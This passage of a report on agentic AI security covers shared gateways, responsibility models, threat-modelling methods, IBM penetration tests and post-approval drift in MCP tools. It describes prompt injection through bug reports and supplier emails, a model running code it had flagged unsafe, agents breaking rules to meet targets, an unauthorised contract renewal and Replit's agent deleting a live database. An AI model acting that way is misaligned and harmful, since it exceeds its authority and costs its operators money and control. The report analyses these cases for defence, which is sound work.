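The redirected payment would meet the first four conditions, because the supplier is genuine and only its account number is wrong. It would fail the rule only if the risk score took account of the recent change of bank. Otherwise, the company would have reviewed the rule once and repeated the same mistake everywhere the rule applied.

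A better rule would depend on what the agent has already done. CoSAI suggests marking an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data, and blocking its access to outside services until the mark is cleared. The company could also mark agents that have read untrusted text, so that an agent that has opened a supplier's email can't change bank details without approval. Neither the mail team nor the database team could enforce this rule alone, because each receives only the requests to its own system, while the gateway receives all of them. This is probably the best technical argument for a shared layer, since the most dangerous attacks on the invoice agent combine several systems.

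Every decision goes into a log that the agent can't alter. AWS compares this to not letting employees edit their own audit records. CoSAI wants each entry to show the agent, the person it acted for, the action, the version of the rule and a number that links all the steps of one job.

If something looks wrong, the security operations team can revoke the invoice agent's credentials or take a smaller step, such as turning off automatic payments so that a clerk has to release each payment. Revocation should also cover any agents to which the invoice agent has passed part of the job.

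### Which team runs each part

The division below is typical, though companies vary.

| Part | Team that usually runs it | What reviewers can test once for all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accounts | Identity team | Whether a retired agent's account still works |
| Task credentials | Identity team | Whether a credential works after its expiry time |
| Tool registry | Platform team, with an architect who assesses each tool | Whether an agent can call an unlisted tool |
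| Gateway | Platform team, with rules from security engineers | Whether it blocks a forbidden payment, and what happens when it breaks down |
| Logs | Security operations team | Whether an agent can change or delete an entry |
| Revocation | Security operations team, through the identity team's systems | How long a withdrawn permission keeps working |

The table includes no business department, but somebody has to decide what the rules should allow. Aurelius and Vitruvius assign this to the business owner, who decides which decisions an agent may make alone and how much money it may put at risk without a person's approval. If the owner doesn't decide, Aurelius and Vitruvius expect developers to give the agent as much autonomy as possible because that is easier to build.

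CoSAI advises companies to extend their current identity systems to agents rather than create separate ones. That suits an identity team that has managed staff and service accounts for years. It also means agents inherit existing faults, such as a supplier database that lets anyone with editing rights change every field.

### When the gateway fails

A shared control can fail for every agent at once. Suppose an agent writes an amount as "50.000", which means fifty thousand in Germany, and the shared gateway parses it as fifty. The gateway lets the payment through despite a €5,000 limit, and would do the same for any of the other 49 agents.

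A second check at the tool or database itself can catch such a mistake. If the payments team has kept its own limit, the payment system will reject the €50,000 transfer. CoSAI requires a second check too, but to prevent confused-deputy attacks and stop agents from gaining extra privileges. The platform team therefore can't take over the whole job from the teams that run the connected systems, and a reviewer still has to test those systems directly.

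The gateway can also stop working. CoSAI wants it to block powerful agents' requests when that happens, which is safe but could stop 50 agents at the end of the month, when the accounts department is busiest. Managers would then press for a way around the gateway. It's better to agree on a fallback in advance, such as having clerks release payments by hand.

### Dividing the work with suppliers

Some of these controls may belong to another company. OpenAI divides responsibility according to who operates each part.

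| Arrangement | The company's part | The supplier's part |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the agent and uses a supplier's model | The agent's software, servers, credentials and access rules | Running the model and processing the data it receives |
| The supplier runs the agent | Who may use the agent, what it may reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve | Security of the service, and keeping customers' data and work apart |
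| The supplier runs the agent, which uses connectors on the company's servers | The connectors, as well as the decisions in the row above | The parts it hosts |

A supplier that stores the agent's passwords or tokens has to protect them, but the company still has to limit the access those credentials give.

Mistakes are easiest to make in the mixed arrangement, where a supplier hosts the agent and the company runs the connector. If the invoice agent sends the connector a change of bank details, the company might assume that the supplier has checked the request. OpenAI says that a connector doesn't become the supplier's responsibility just because a remote agent calls it, so the company has to decide whether to accept the change.

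CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) goes into more detail and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get personal data out of a customer chatbot. The model's maker is accountable for the model's resistance to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolation that limits the damage. The application's developer should have restricted the chatbot's access to the data, and the company that deployed it should have classified the data and prepared for incidents. A review after the attack then has to establish which of these controls failed and who has to repair each one. However, CoSAI's summary marks several layers as shared, so a company has to divide those layers into smaller parts before each part has a single accountable party.

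The division can also depend on how much an agent does by itself. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes, illustrated with a calendar assistant:

| Scope | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 1: No agency | Finds free times, and a person books the meeting |
| 2: Prescribed agency | Books the meeting after a person approves |
| 3: Supervised agency | Books the meeting without further approval once a person asks |
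| 4: Full agency | Notices in a meeting summary that people agreed to meet, and books it unprompted |

The matrix lists stronger controls for each higher scope. For example, agents need their own authentication from scope 3. A platform team could prepare and test a standard environment for each scope. But the scopes measure an agent's independence better than the harm it could do. The invoice agent could lose €200,000 in a day whether a clerk started each batch (scope 3) or it started whenever an email arrived (scope 4).

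The matrix doesn't divide duties between the customer and the supplier. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* does so using the company's older rule for cloud services, under which AWS secures the cloud and customers secure what they put in it. CoSAI instead links responsibility to the agent's autonomy. When a person starts every action, the user or the company deploying the agent is mainly accountable. As the agent becomes more independent, accountability moves towards its developer, and at the highest levels of autonomy the provider of the agent platform shares it.

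Suppliers have an interest in how these responsibilities are divided, since they don't have to pay for the duties they assign to customers. OpenAI holds the deploying organisation responsible for the outcome. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) says that when researchers reported flaws in AI products, almost all the vendors replied that it was not their problem, because they considered themselves responsible only for the security of the model itself and treated prompt injection as out of scope. If a customer relied on such a vendor to deal with prompt injection, nobody would be dealing with it.

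Like suppliers, Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) places final responsibility on the customer's side. It spreads controls across five roles in the supply chain but makes an "Agent Owner" accountable for all the agent's actions, and the owner cannot delegate that accountability. This is reasonable for decisions only the customer can make, such as whether an agent may pay suppliers, but less so for a fault in a hosted service that the customer cannot inspect. For instance, if the supplier hosts the agent's memory, the customer may be unable to test for itself whether the memory clears after each invoice. Before signing, the customer can ask the supplier to state in writing, for each line of the customer's threat model, which controls it provides and what evidence it can show.

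### Models as powerful insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, dated 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive proposes treating models as insider risks, like employees with powerful access, which gives identity teams another argument (Nadella, 2026). Such employees can cause harm without malice, by making a mistake or coming under an attacker's control. Nadella points out that companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions, even though nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data or internal settings the way engineers can trace what ordinary software does to a particular piece of code.

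Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A supplier may provide the model, but the company should control what the model can reach and do, using controls that sit outside it. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. He accepts that models can test one another, but warns that a company could end up with one opaque model watching another. He therefore wants records that people can read and that don't depend on the model's account of what it did.

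Identity teams already create employees' accounts when they join, change their access when they move jobs and close their accounts when they leave. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella said every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Few companies put identity teams in charge of agent security, but managing agents this way would give those teams a much larger part in it.

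The comparison also shows that the identity team should enforce the invoice agent's limits but not choose them. Neely observes that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions that different people answer. In most companies, finance decides who may sign for a payment, and the identity team sets up the access.

Agents are also harder to manage than employees in some ways. A dishonest clerk is one person, but the same model might run all 50 of the company's agents, so an email that fools one could fool the rest. Nadella argues that no important outcome should depend on a single model. Using several models would help if they had different weaknesses, but many are vulnerable to prompt injection.

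Microsoft sells identity software for agents, so it gains if customers adopt this view. Nadella also writes that a model provider's assurances don't relieve customers of responsibility, which is good advice for customers and also convenient for providers.

### A valid payment that nobody authorised

The agent in OpenAI's example tries to renew a document-signing subscription, which is a hard test for shared controls. Suppose the renewal costs €3,000 and the supplier is already approved. The agent's account is genuine, its credential is current, the payment tool is in the registry and the amount is within the limit. The payment would also pass CoSAI's sample rule, unless something raised the risk score. It would be logged as an ordinary transaction, but the company would have a new contract that nobody with the authority to sign had agreed to.

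More testing of the gateway wouldn't reveal the problem, because the gateway works as designed. OpenAI's criterion is whether renewing the subscription is part of the task the agent was given. Neither the platform team nor the identity team can tell that from a valid credential.

Supporters of the shared layer can reply that the permission was too broad. The agent may pay any approved supplier up to €5,000. The purchasing system could instead authorise one task at a time, such as paying invoice 1182 from a named supplier, against purchase order 5531, up to €2,400. An internet standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry details like these. Nobody has approved an order for the renewal, so the agent would have no token for it and would have to ask the head of procurement for permission.

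This narrows the gap a great deal, as long as the task description doesn't come from the model. CoSAI allows tokens to include a statement of the agent's intent, such as "process_invoice". If the model supplied that statement, hidden text in an email could change it. Even without an attack, the agent might label the renewal as invoice processing, since renewing the subscription does help it process invoices.

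Narrow permissions also create more work. Rent, electricity and emergency repairs often have no purchase order, so each would need an exception or a person's approval. AWS warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. The head of procurement might then approve the renewal without noticing that it was a contract. The company could reduce these requests by giving standing permission for regular bills, but somebody would have to decide which bills count as regular.

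The agent might also commit the company to spending without making a payment. It could accept the renewal by emailing a reply to the supplier's reminder, and the invoice would arrive a month later. A token that limits payments would not stop that email. The company would need a separate rule for outgoing messages, such as the fixed templates in the worked threat model.

Some facts never reach the shared layer. If the clerks are withholding payment in a dispute over faulty goods, a token for that invoice would still permit the payment. The gateway could block it only if a clerk had marked the order as disputed.

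## Do agents need new threat-modelling methods?

Shared controls can stop a disputed payment or an unwanted renewal only if somebody has anticipated it, which is the purpose of threat modelling. If security teams' current methods can find such problems, a company's existing reviewers can review agents after some training. If agents need new methods, the specialists who know those methods have a stronger claim to lead the review. Teams that deploy agents would also find it harder to work alone, since many are still learning the old methods.

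### What STRIDE misses

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that agents need a new method and proposes one called MAESTRO. Huang compares six existing methods, including STRIDE; PASTA, which simulates attacks to judge their effect on the business; and LINDDUN, which deals with privacy. Huang considers all six useful but none sufficient for agents. STRIDE, for example, does not cover attacks on machine learning, the unpredictable decisions of an autonomous agent, or the effects of several agents on one another.

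The first of these complaints is partly that analysts will probably overlook attacks they have never heard of. Corrupting a model's training data fits STRIDE's tampering category, and copying a model by sending it thousands of queries fits information disclosure. A list of such examples would solve the problem without a new method.

Unpredictable decisions are a bigger problem. When the invoice agent renews the document-signing subscription, nobody uses a false identity or alters data, and the agent gains no new power. An analyst could answer all 49 STRIDE questions about the agent without finding the renewal, because STRIDE is designed to find attacks and the renewal involves no attacker.

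The Cloud Security Alliance adds that STRIDE suits systems whose trust boundaries are fairly static, whereas an agent's boundaries depend on what the model does while it runs. This is only partly true of the invoice agent. Its boundary with the payment system stays fixed, and a payment limit there works whatever the model does. But a supplier record stops being trustworthy as soon as the agent copies text from an email into it, and a diagram drawn before launch won't show that unless someone asks where each field comes from. The objection is much stronger for an agent that can find and connect to new tools by itself, because the diagram will lack some of those connections.

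### OWASP's two lists

OWASP takes a middle position. It says that STRIDE and PASTA "must be expanded or mapped to AI vulnerabilities", but it leaves companies free to choose a method, partly because an elaborate one can put newcomers off. Its own contribution is a list of threats, which had 15 entries in the first version, from February 2025. The December 2025 version has 17, with the addition of abuse of the protocols that connect agents and compromise of the supply chain.

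An analyst applies the list by answering six questions about what the agent can do. Each yes brings in a group of threats.

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; actions that nobody can trace | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Poisoned memory; false information that builds on itself | Yes, until the company clears its memory after each invoice |
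| Does it act through tools? | Misused tools; excessive privileges; overload; unexpected code execution; protocol abuse; supply chain compromise | Yes |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Stolen or imitated identities | Yes |
| Does it need people to do its job? | Overwhelmed approvers; people whom the agent misleads | Yes, to approve new bank details |
| Does it work with other agents? | Poisoned messages; people exploiting trust between agents; rogue agents | Not yet |

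The first five answers leave 14 threats to consider. Some can be ruled out quickly, for instance because the invoice agent doesn't write or run code. At least five of the 17 are already in STRIDE. Poisoned memory is tampering, overload is denial of service, and the threats about tracing, identity and privileges match three other categories. The list adds more to STRIDE where no attacker is needed, as with misaligned behaviour, and where the weak point is a person. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an employee trusts false bank details supplied by an assistant, which closely resembles the attack that Bargury demonstrated on Copilot.

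OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, also from December 2025, is a shorter list for teams that need to set priorities. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example of each. In the example for exploitation of trust, an attacker uses an assistant's memory to influence how it checks a supplier payment against company policy. The assistant reports that it has checked the payment, and a finance employee approves it, although it is fraudulent. In the example for cascading failures, one security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond to its alert by shutting down parts of the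 network.

The Top 10 is easier to use because it is short, but it has no separate entry for overload or for actions that nobody can trace. The longer list and STRIDE include both. A team that used only the Top 10 might never ask whether it could prove from the logs which clerk had told the invoice agent to pay.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) divides an agent into seven layers and lists threats for each. The table applies the layers to the invoice agent. The threats come from Huang, and the last column shows who in a typical company would know most about each layer.

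| Layer | Part of the invoice agent | One threat | Who knows it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger planted in the model | The model's supplier |
| 2. Data operations | Supplier records and documents | Someone alters stored data | Database and document store teams |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness and its software libraries | Malicious code in a library | The agent's developers |
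| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An intruder moves from one server to others | Platform team |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | False data in the logs hides an attack | Security operations team |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and approvals, across all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI agent that looks for intruders | Security and identity teams |
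| 7. Agent ecosystem | Its business use, and the people and other agents it deals with | Someone manipulates the agent's goals | Accounts team |

Analysts work in six steps. They divide the system into layers, look for threats within each layer, look for threats that cross layers, rank the threats by likelihood and impact, plan controls, and then implement the controls and monitor for new threats. Looking for threats that cross layers matters most for the invoice agent, whose worst failures involve several systems. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the server where an agent runs (layer 4) and corrupts the agent's data (layer 2), which damages the next version of the model (layer 1).

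MAESTRO's wide view is more useful to some companies than to others. A company that rents its model from a supplier can do little about planted triggers except ask the supplier what it has tested, so it may spend hours on layer 1 and still have no control to add. MAESTRO also requires knowledge that no single team has, as the last column shows, so it is easiest to use in a company that already has someone to bring the teams together.

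The Cloud Security Alliance has also published an example of MAESTRO applied to OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to build agents. Its analysis places the product mainly in layer 3, with direct connections to layers 1, 2, 5 and 6. The analysis is, by its own description, theoretical. It shows that analysts can sort a real product into layers, but not that doing so uncovers flaws they would otherwise have missed.

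### MITRE ATLAS and STPA-Sec

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data, and lists known techniques for each. An analyst checks, stage by stage, which techniques would work on the invoice agent and whether anyone would notice. The analyst can also use the case studies in ATLAS to show a sceptical manager that somebody has already carried out a similar attack.

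The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both ATLAS and OWASP's work for threat modelling, but they expect gaps because such frameworks focus on weaknesses of language models rather than on agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network have asked for an extension of ATLAS. Even a complete catalogue of known attacks would omit attacks that nobody has tried yet, as well as a harmful renewal that involves no attack.

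The system-theoretic methods that the agencies recommend include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security version, STPA-Sec. STPA comes from safety engineering, where serious accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. The renewal is that kind of accident. The method has four steps, and analysts can use it on a design or on a system already in use.

1. The analysts list the losses that the company wants to prevent, such as paying the wrong party, revealing contract prices or signing a contract that nobody authorised.
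2. They draw who or what gives orders to each part of the system and what information comes back. Accounts staff instruct the agent, the agent instructs the payment system, and an approver decides on new bank details.
3. For each order, they ask when it would cause a loss to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out how each of these could happen, including through an attacker's interference.

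Suppose the drawing for the invoice agent contains five kinds of order: pay an invoice, edit a record, send an email, approve a bank change and stop the agent. With four questions about each, there are 20 to answer. One is when a payment would cause a loss. An accounts clerk could answer that it would during a dispute over faulty goods, the case missing from the worked threat model. But the method only produces this answer if a clerk takes part, so adopting STPA-Sec makes a security team more dependent on the team that deploys the agent.

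The agencies recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for finding the underlying causes of an incident. They refer readers to general materials from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rather than explaining how to apply either method to an agent. A company would therefore have to work out much of the detail itself, or hire someone who had used the methods elsewhere.

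### One attack under three methods

One threat in the worked threat model was a thief who gets the agent to change a supplier's telephone number. A month later, the thief asks the company to change the supplier's bank account, and answers when the approver calls to check the request. Suppose the company has protected the bank details but not yet the telephone number.

Analysts who apply STRIDE to one part at a time would find two of the threats involved. The thief poses as the supplier, which is spoofing, and uses the agent to make an edit that outsiders aren't allowed to make, which is elevation of privilege. The analysts might then decide that the telephone call deals with both, since STRIDE doesn't require them to check whether the call depends on data that the agent can change. If their diagram shows the supplier database as an outside party, they won't ask about tampering with its contents,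 because STRIDE applies only spoofing and repudiation to outside parties. They would do better to draw the database as a data store and ask who can edit each field, or to follow Schneider's advice and apply STRIDE to the whole path.

With MAESTRO, the false telephone number is altered data in layer 2, the manipulated agent belongs to layer 7, and the approval rule is in layer 6. However, the threats Huang lists for layer 6 all concern AI agents that do security work, so analysts who use the list have no reason to consider a person with a wrong telephone number. They are most likely to notice this problem in the next step, if they ask how false data in layer 2 could defeat a control in layer 6.

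Analysts using STPA-Sec treat the approver as part of the system from the start. They ask when approving a change of bank account would cause a loss, and the obvious answer is when the new account belongs to a thief. They then have to explain why the approver might believe it belongs to the supplier. That leads them to the telephone call, then to the number on file, then to the agent's permission to edit that number.

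An analyst who already knows about the attack could find it with any of these methods, so the comparison is an illustration rather than a test. The methods differ in how much they leave to experience. STRIDE is quick to learn, but it relies on someone noticing that two separate findings are related. STPA-Sec includes that step in its procedure, but drawing all the orders and feedback in a large system takes longer than filling in a table of threats.

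### Two penetration tests by IBM Research

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes penetration tests that IBM Research ran on two proprietary agent products in 2025. Earlier research had mostly examined open-source agents, and the researchers wanted to know whether companies with stricter coding standards and formal reviews had avoided the same weaknesses.

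The first product is an assistant that helps developers fix bugs in code hosted on GitHub. When the code's owner tags a bug report, the assistant looks for the cause. With the owner's permission, it also writes a fix for a developer to approve. The testers received the product's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and worked on a copy they could attack without disrupting customers. They considered two kinds of attacker: an outsider who can only read code and report bugs, and the owner of one project who wants to reach the servers or other people's projects.

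An outsider could attack the assistant through a bug report. When a report contradicted the actual code, the assistant often relied on the report, so a false one could influence the fix it proposed. An attacker could also hide instructions in the report that the assistant would read but people viewing the normal page wouldn't see. The assistant gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so attackers could practise on their own projects first. The testers then ran their own commands on the company's servers, where they could reach stored copies of other projects that used the assistant.

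The second product lets customers build chatbots and add tools to them. The testers looked for ways an ordinary customer could get more access than the platform was supposed to allow. The platform ran customers' code with few restrictions. The model identified one of the testers' requests as potentially unsafe, but wrote and ran the code anyway. Another feature ran code without involving the model, so the model had no opportunity to refuse unsafe requests. The testers found internal certificates and system information on the server, and data left over from earlier sessions that could have exposed one customer's work to another.

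Afterwards the researchers asked the developers what protections they had put in place. The team behind the bug-fixing assistant relied on user approval, saying that when users tag a report, "they are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But users can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see. The team also checked commands against lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, but some permitted commands could do more than the developers realised.

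The developers had also assumed that the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. Its monitoring was meant to detect unusual activity, but it raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The second product's developers expected customers to add safeguards before using their chatbots for real work.

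Much of this evidence supports relying on the existing security team. Eykholt and colleagues describe many vulnerabilities in AI systems as "not fundamentally novel". Isolating code that might be hostile, blocking unnecessary outgoing connections and removing old credentials from servers are standard practice. The researchers' threat model for the bug-fixing assistant listed possible attackers, their targets and their goals, much as a threat model of ordinary software would. They had to understand prompt injection, but they didn't need a new method.

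Supporters of specialists can point out that the weaknesses in both products remained after a company's normal development and review. The reviewers knew their infrastructure well, but their knowledge came from applications with a fixed set of functions. An agent can write new code in response to a stranger's text and run it from inside the company's network. OpenAI reports a related case in which two conventional flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless until US government testers combined them with an attack that took control of the agent.

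The tests suggest that the reviewers' main mistake was to carry over assumptions without checking whether the agent made them false. A company could address that by also asking, in its normal review, what assumptions the design relies on about the people who approve the agent's actions, and what assumptions the monitoring relies on about where an attack comes from. An experienced security engineer could ask both questions, but would need to know enough about agents to recognise a wrong answer. Two products are a small sample, and the study doesn't identify which threat-modelling method either development team used, so it can't show whether MAESTRO or OWASP's lists would have prevented the flaws.

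Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers had already added many familiar defences, such as lists of permitted users and isolated environments for tools. But the rules apply at several levels and override one another in complicated ways, so a user can easily write a valid rule that doesn't do what they intended. By default, the main session runs outside an isolated environment, usually with all of the user's privileges, so an attacker who steered it might be able to turn off OpenClaw's protections. The researchers regard this as a consequence of giving an agent so much power rather than as a bug. A good threat model would reveal the danger, but somebody would still have to decide whether to reduce the agent's power or accept the risk.

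They propose making less of the work depend on expertise. They think agents have become too complex for typical developers and users to secure, and want researchers to provide ready-made protections, such as isolated environments that a developer can add with a simple command. That would favour having a platform team install these protections for every agent.

### What companies and researchers told NIST

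In March 2026, the US standards body NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on how to secure AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises them for the Technology Policy Institute. The most common position, supported by Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi among others, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating new ones. But the respondents also treated agents as different in kind from ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and multi-step actions.

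NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result. Respondents widely agreed that agents present novel threats and that concerns about these threats discourage companies from adopting agents. They also widely agreed that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

Respondents differed more in emphasis. The search company Perplexity told NIST that agents change core assumptions about the separation of code and data, the limits of authority and the predictability of software. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a published version of that response. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, considered many of the questions old, such as how to control access and monitor actions, but thought the field lacked mature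 frameworks for the new ones, because companies now have to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for some of the challenges that agents pose. It puts actions outside an agent's intended scope first among these challenges, whether they result from an attack, a bad instruction or a series of small errors.

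Incident response has the same gap as STRIDE. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that US federal rules and guidance on security incidents don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. If the invoice agent renews a contract by mistake, nobody has broken in, so a company that follows those rules closely might not open an investigation.

OpenAI's published advice mostly adapts familiar ideas. The method behind the worked threat model, for example, is to trace data from an untrusted source to a dangerous operation, much as security engineers have long done to find flaws in ordinary software. In teaching slides, UT Austin credits OpenAI with this way of describing attacks on agents, and calls prompt injection an old class of bug on a new surface. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to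 social engineering, in which a criminal deceives a person into helping. Companies already guard against social engineering by limiting what one employee can do alone, and they can limit agents the same way.

Respondents also had commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon and Microsoft sell products designed around existing frameworks. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST chose one design for agent identity, every other company would have to build around it. Still, agreement among so many companies with different products is better evidence than any one supplier's opinion.

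Most companies should probably keep the diagrams and STRIDE, use OWASP's six questions as a reminder, and add the questions from STPA-Sec for agents that can take consequential actions. Security engineers could learn to do this without becoming AI specialists. The case for using AI specialists is stronger when an agent keeps long-term memories, runs code that it wrote itself or relies on other agents, because experience with ordinary software is then more likely to mislead the reviewer.

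### How well the methods work

This advice rests on reasoning and expert opinion rather than measured results. Huang doesn't report how many threats teams found with and without MAESTRO. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA-Sec without reporting a trial on an agent. According to Sotiropoulos, OWASP's lists draw on real incidents and hundreds of contributors. That is a good reason to take the threats seriously, but it doesn't show that using the lists prevents more harm than spending the same time on STRIDE. The IBM tests found real flaws, but the researchers didn't compare methods.

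Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu objects to sorting threats by type of attack, because two attacks with the same label may need controls in different places. For instance, an attack on the model and a false document in the agent's memory might both count as hostile input. Chu instead sorts attacks by the part of the system they affect and by how long they take. Like Huang's method, Chu's has seven layers, but the layers differ, with separate ones for memory and tool use. Analysts who want a layered method therefore have to choose between at least two sets of layers.

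Chu found that research concentrates on fast attacks. Only 9 of 144 classifications (6.3%) concerned slow or hidden attacks on groups of agents, on outside suppliers of tools or on oversight. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that span several sessions, although one paper reported planting false memories with a success rate of 98.2%. A company that judged its invoice agent by such benchmarks would learn little about the risk of a thief planting a telephone number and using it a month later. Chu classified all the papers alone and allowed for small errors in the counts, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentage.

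There is also little evidence about threat models written by AI. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* explains how the company's Codex Security tool drafts a short threat model from a project's code, for people to correct. The draft should cover familiar matters such as untrusted inputs, trust boundaries and sensitive data. If the tool's findings seem wrong, OpenAI advises users to edit the draft first. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how many threats the draft misses. A draft based on code also can't include facts that aren't in the code, such as the clerks' habit of holding back payment during a dispute.

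A practitioner at Okta asked Anthropic's Claude to apply STRIDE to a software feature and quickly received about 20 threats. The practitioner found the list a useful start, but compared it to the work of a clever 12-year-old with "a general lack of nuance". This was one person's opinion of one attempt, and newer models would probably do better. The review of language models in software security mentioned earlier covers too few studies of threat modelling to settle the question.

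A company can run a small test of its own. Two teams analyse the invoice agent separately, one with STRIDE and the other with STPA-Sec, and then compare their lists. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area. If the teams find *a* and *b* threats, and *c* of these are on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose the STRIDE team finds 20 threats, the STPA-Sec team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25 different threats, so about five are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the company should expect more than five missing threats.

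Counting threats also gives a trivial threat the same weight as a stolen payment. The red team should therefore attack the agent without seeing either list, and the company should record which list, if any, contained each attack that worked. It should also record how many hours each team spent and how many of that team's findings led to a repair. One agent is too few to show which method is better in general, but after testing about ten, the company would know which method finds the threats that matter in its own systems and whether its existing reviewers can use that method without a specialist.

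## Does a review done before launch stay valid?

Even a threat model that lists every threat on launch day describes the agent only as it was that day. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation wants to avoid delays, so it gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents later start to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow then gains all of the agent's access.

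A better first review would have found the excessive permissions, but it could not have found the other agents' trust, which developed later. The minor tool may have been safe when the organisation approved it.

### What changes after approval

Tools change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. Just over half (51.1%) had changed what they advertise, and 40.6% had done so silently, for example by rewriting a description under the same name. The study also found that 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host. Many of them may only have changed hosting company, but the agent's data then goes to a machine that nobody reviewed. The registry doesn't record the definitions of individual tools, so it can't show whether those changed too.

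Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. If an agent used five typical servers, and they changed independently, the chance of at least one change in a month would be:

1 − (1 − 0.119)⁵ ≈ 47%

Most such changes are harmless, but some aren't. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* describes a server that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. The first 15 versions did only that. The next version secretly copied every email to the developer's server. According to Koi, the security company that discovered this in September 2025, the developer used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects. A reviewer who examined any of the first 15 versions would have had good reason to approve the tool.

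An update made in good faith can also invalidate a threat model. Suppose the payment tool has always paid the bank account on the supplier's record, and an update adds an optional field for a different account number. Every old request still works, so ordinary software tests pass. But the agent can now send money to a thief's account without changing the supplier's record, so the company's rule about approving changes to bank details no longer protects it.

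In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 changes that kept every old request valid. Of these, 412 let the agent send something it couldn't send before. At least 76 added or widened a field that affects what the agent acts on, where data goes or how an action runs. In one real case, an update to a tool that runs commands let the agent choose the command interpreter, so a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer covered everything the tool could run.

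The researchers also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools. They could determine how six of them behaved, and none of the six asked the user to approve a tool again after it was widened. Microsoft's VS Code, for instance, identifies a tool by its name, so the old approval carries over to the new version.

A new model can behave worse than the one it replaces. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents 40 tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to meet a performance target. They compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, but only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40%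 for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Newer models have since replaced these, and the tasks were artificial. Still, a company that gives an agent a target, such as paying 95% of invoices by Friday, can't assume that a newer model will follow the rules at least as well as the old one.

Permissions tend to grow because people add them when a task fails and rarely take them away. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call this "scope creep". Of the 21 agent systems they studied, only two offered a way to narrow an agent's permissions again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they attribute to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

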